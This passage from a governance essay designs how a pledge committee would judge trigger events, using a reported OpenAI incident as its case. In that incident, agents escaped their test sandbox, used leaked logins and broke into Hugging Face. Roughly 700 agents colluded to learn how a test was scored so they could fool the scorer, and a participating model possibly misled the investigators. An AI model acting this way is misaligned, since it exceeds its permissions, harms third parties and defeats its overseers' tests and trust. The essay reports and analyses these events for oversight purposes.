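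A faster procedure would have saved only a few days. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, a day after an internal alert, so its employees could hardly have reported it to the committee much earlier. Waiting for the full reports would have delayed the committee by another month, even though the reports did not change the answer for July.

### Logins in May and a better trigger

The August report raised a new question about dates. On 13 May an OpenAI agent looked for a file using a Hugging Face login that someone had accidentally made public. On 26 May other agents used six such logins to create a repository (a shared folder for code or data) on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking the activity on 26 May to the July breach.

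If using a stranger's leaked login counts as unauthorised access, the trigger had already occurred in May. Under the CDS market's 60-day limit, evidence that first appeared on 26 August could support a finding only for events since 27 June. Step 4 counts from the day the evidence became public, so the committee could consider the May events.

The new dates should not affect a stoppage that is already under way. An engineer who signed on 1 June, for example, would be released mid-stoppage if the pledge recognised only the first unauthorised access and that access was found to have happened in May, before she signed. Step 1 treats each occurrence separately, so the July event still binds her. Step 9 prevents the May events from adding another three months to the stoppage.

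However, the trigger needs more work. Read literally, it would cover a criminal who uses a lab's chatbot to break into a shop's website, which could happen every week. It might also cover an agent that logs into a stranger's account and changes nothing. OpenAI reported on 28 July that in two of the four accounts on other services, its models had only read the contents. OpenAI distinguished this "account-level" access from the "platform-level" compromise of Hugging Face.

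A drafter could borrow that distinction: "An AI system that a lab is running for its own training, testing or research breaks into a third party's systems, beyond the accounts of individual users, without permission." This wording would cover the July break-in but not break-ins by criminals who use the lab's products. It would probably also exclude the logins in May. Pledgers who consider any escape onto the internet serious would want a broader trigger, but they should choose it before signing.

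### The same breach as "a serious loss of control"

If the trigger event had been "a serious loss of control", the committee would have had the same admission from OpenAI on 24 July, but its members could reasonably have disagreed about what it meant.

| Meaning of "loss of control" | Evidence from the breach | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system does something its operator tried to prevent | The agents left their isolated test environment | Yes, from 21 July |
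| The operator does not know what the system is doing | The break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July | Yes, once OpenAI published these dates in August |
| The operator tries to stop the system and cannot | OpenAI repaired an internal system that agents had compromised and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day; OpenAI shut the models down after it understood what was happening | Disputed |

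The last meaning is the hardest to apply. The early July repairs failed to contain the agents, which supports "yes". But the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, so they had not really tried to stop them. They succeeded once they did try, and OpenAI had shut down the research model and related models by the end of July.

Members could disagree just as easily about whether the event was "serious". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without some of the safeguards on its products, so the tests may reveal little about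 those products. A member who applied Delaware's requirement that harm last for years would probably vote "no".

The evidence about what the agents were trying to do changed over the summer. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the breach, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

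Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer.

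A member who voted "no" in July because the agents seemed harmless might have voted "yes" in late August. Her first vote would still have been reasonable. As Linklaters says of credit events, a judgement on incomplete evidence can be sound even if later evidence contradicts it. But the procedure has to let pledgers reopen the question, which step 6 does.

Even this investigation left much of the question unanswered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at a short period in July. Wijk and colleagues also agreed not to examine whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A committee would want to know both when deciding how serious the loss of control was.

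The committee would also have to be careful about how much it relied on the report. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators said they had noted anything important that it removed. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its models. Because they had far too much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. If all eleven committee members based their votes on this report, they could all make the same mistake. Any member who had helped with the investigation should step aside, since she would be judging her own work.

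If seven members voted "yes" and four voted "no" or "not proven", the reviewers would have to choose a meaning for "loss of control" that the pledgers had never agreed on. They could not simply use OpenAI's "critical" threshold, because OpenAI said on 28 July that it would finish its review before taking the matter to its internal safety bodies.

The broad trigger does have one advantage, which is that it might have been met weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they decided the test could continue. Either episode might have counted as a loss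 of control, whereas the narrower trigger required access to someone else's systems. But only OpenAI had the evidence at the time, so a committee limited to public documents would have learned of it too late.

Pledgers could use the two triggers for different actions. A proven break-in would start the stoppage, while a suspected loss of control would lead pledgers to demand an independent investigation into a list of questions set out in the pledge. METR has suggested a similar sequence for investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

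### Signs that the procedure is failing

Repeated adjournments are the easiest sign to spot. Under the broad trigger, the committee could have waited in July for Hugging Face's technical account, then for the Black Hat talk, and then for the reports of 26 August. Each delay would have sounded sensible, but together they would have lasted more than a month. Linklaters thought a committee that adjourns to wait for information should say so publicly, but should not announce a provisional view that might change. A pledge could go further by allowing only one adjournment, for a named document, and requiring members to vote on what they have if it does not arrive.

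If pledgers resubmit a question for new dates, the definition may not identify a clear moment, as happened with Ardagh. New evidence about an old event is a good reason to reopen a question. But if pledgers submit the same documents for 13 May, 26 May, 8 July and 11 July, they probably disagree about what "access" means. The group that maintains the definitions should clarify the word for future events, while the committee applies the existing wording to this one. The procedure can also cause unnecessary repeats. Linklaters found that CDS traders had to submit a separate question to provide more information, so step 4 lets anyone add documents to an open question.

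If members do not explain their votes, pledgers who see an 8–3 result cannot tell whether the three dissenters honestly doubt the evidence or would never vote for a stoppage. Reasons from the minority would help, and Linklaters expected such reasons to show traders that a dissenting view can be legitimate. The secretary could also publish how often each member has dissented, using codes if members' names must stay secret. Several dissents in the same direction would not prove bias, but they would justify asking for better explanations.

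Vacancies can prevent the committee from making a finding. If two of the eleven seats are vacant, reaching the required nine votes takes unanimity, so one member can block a finding. If three are vacant, the committee cannot reach nine. Requiring 80% of the votes cast would avoid that deadlock, but with eight members voting, the threshold would be seven and two members could block a finding. Linklaters recommended filling vacancies on the CDS committees during the year and setting the committees' size at a number they could fill. A pledge committee should call in a substitute as soon as a member leaves. If it cannot keep eleven seats filled, its signers should agree on a smaller committee and a new threshold before the next question arises.
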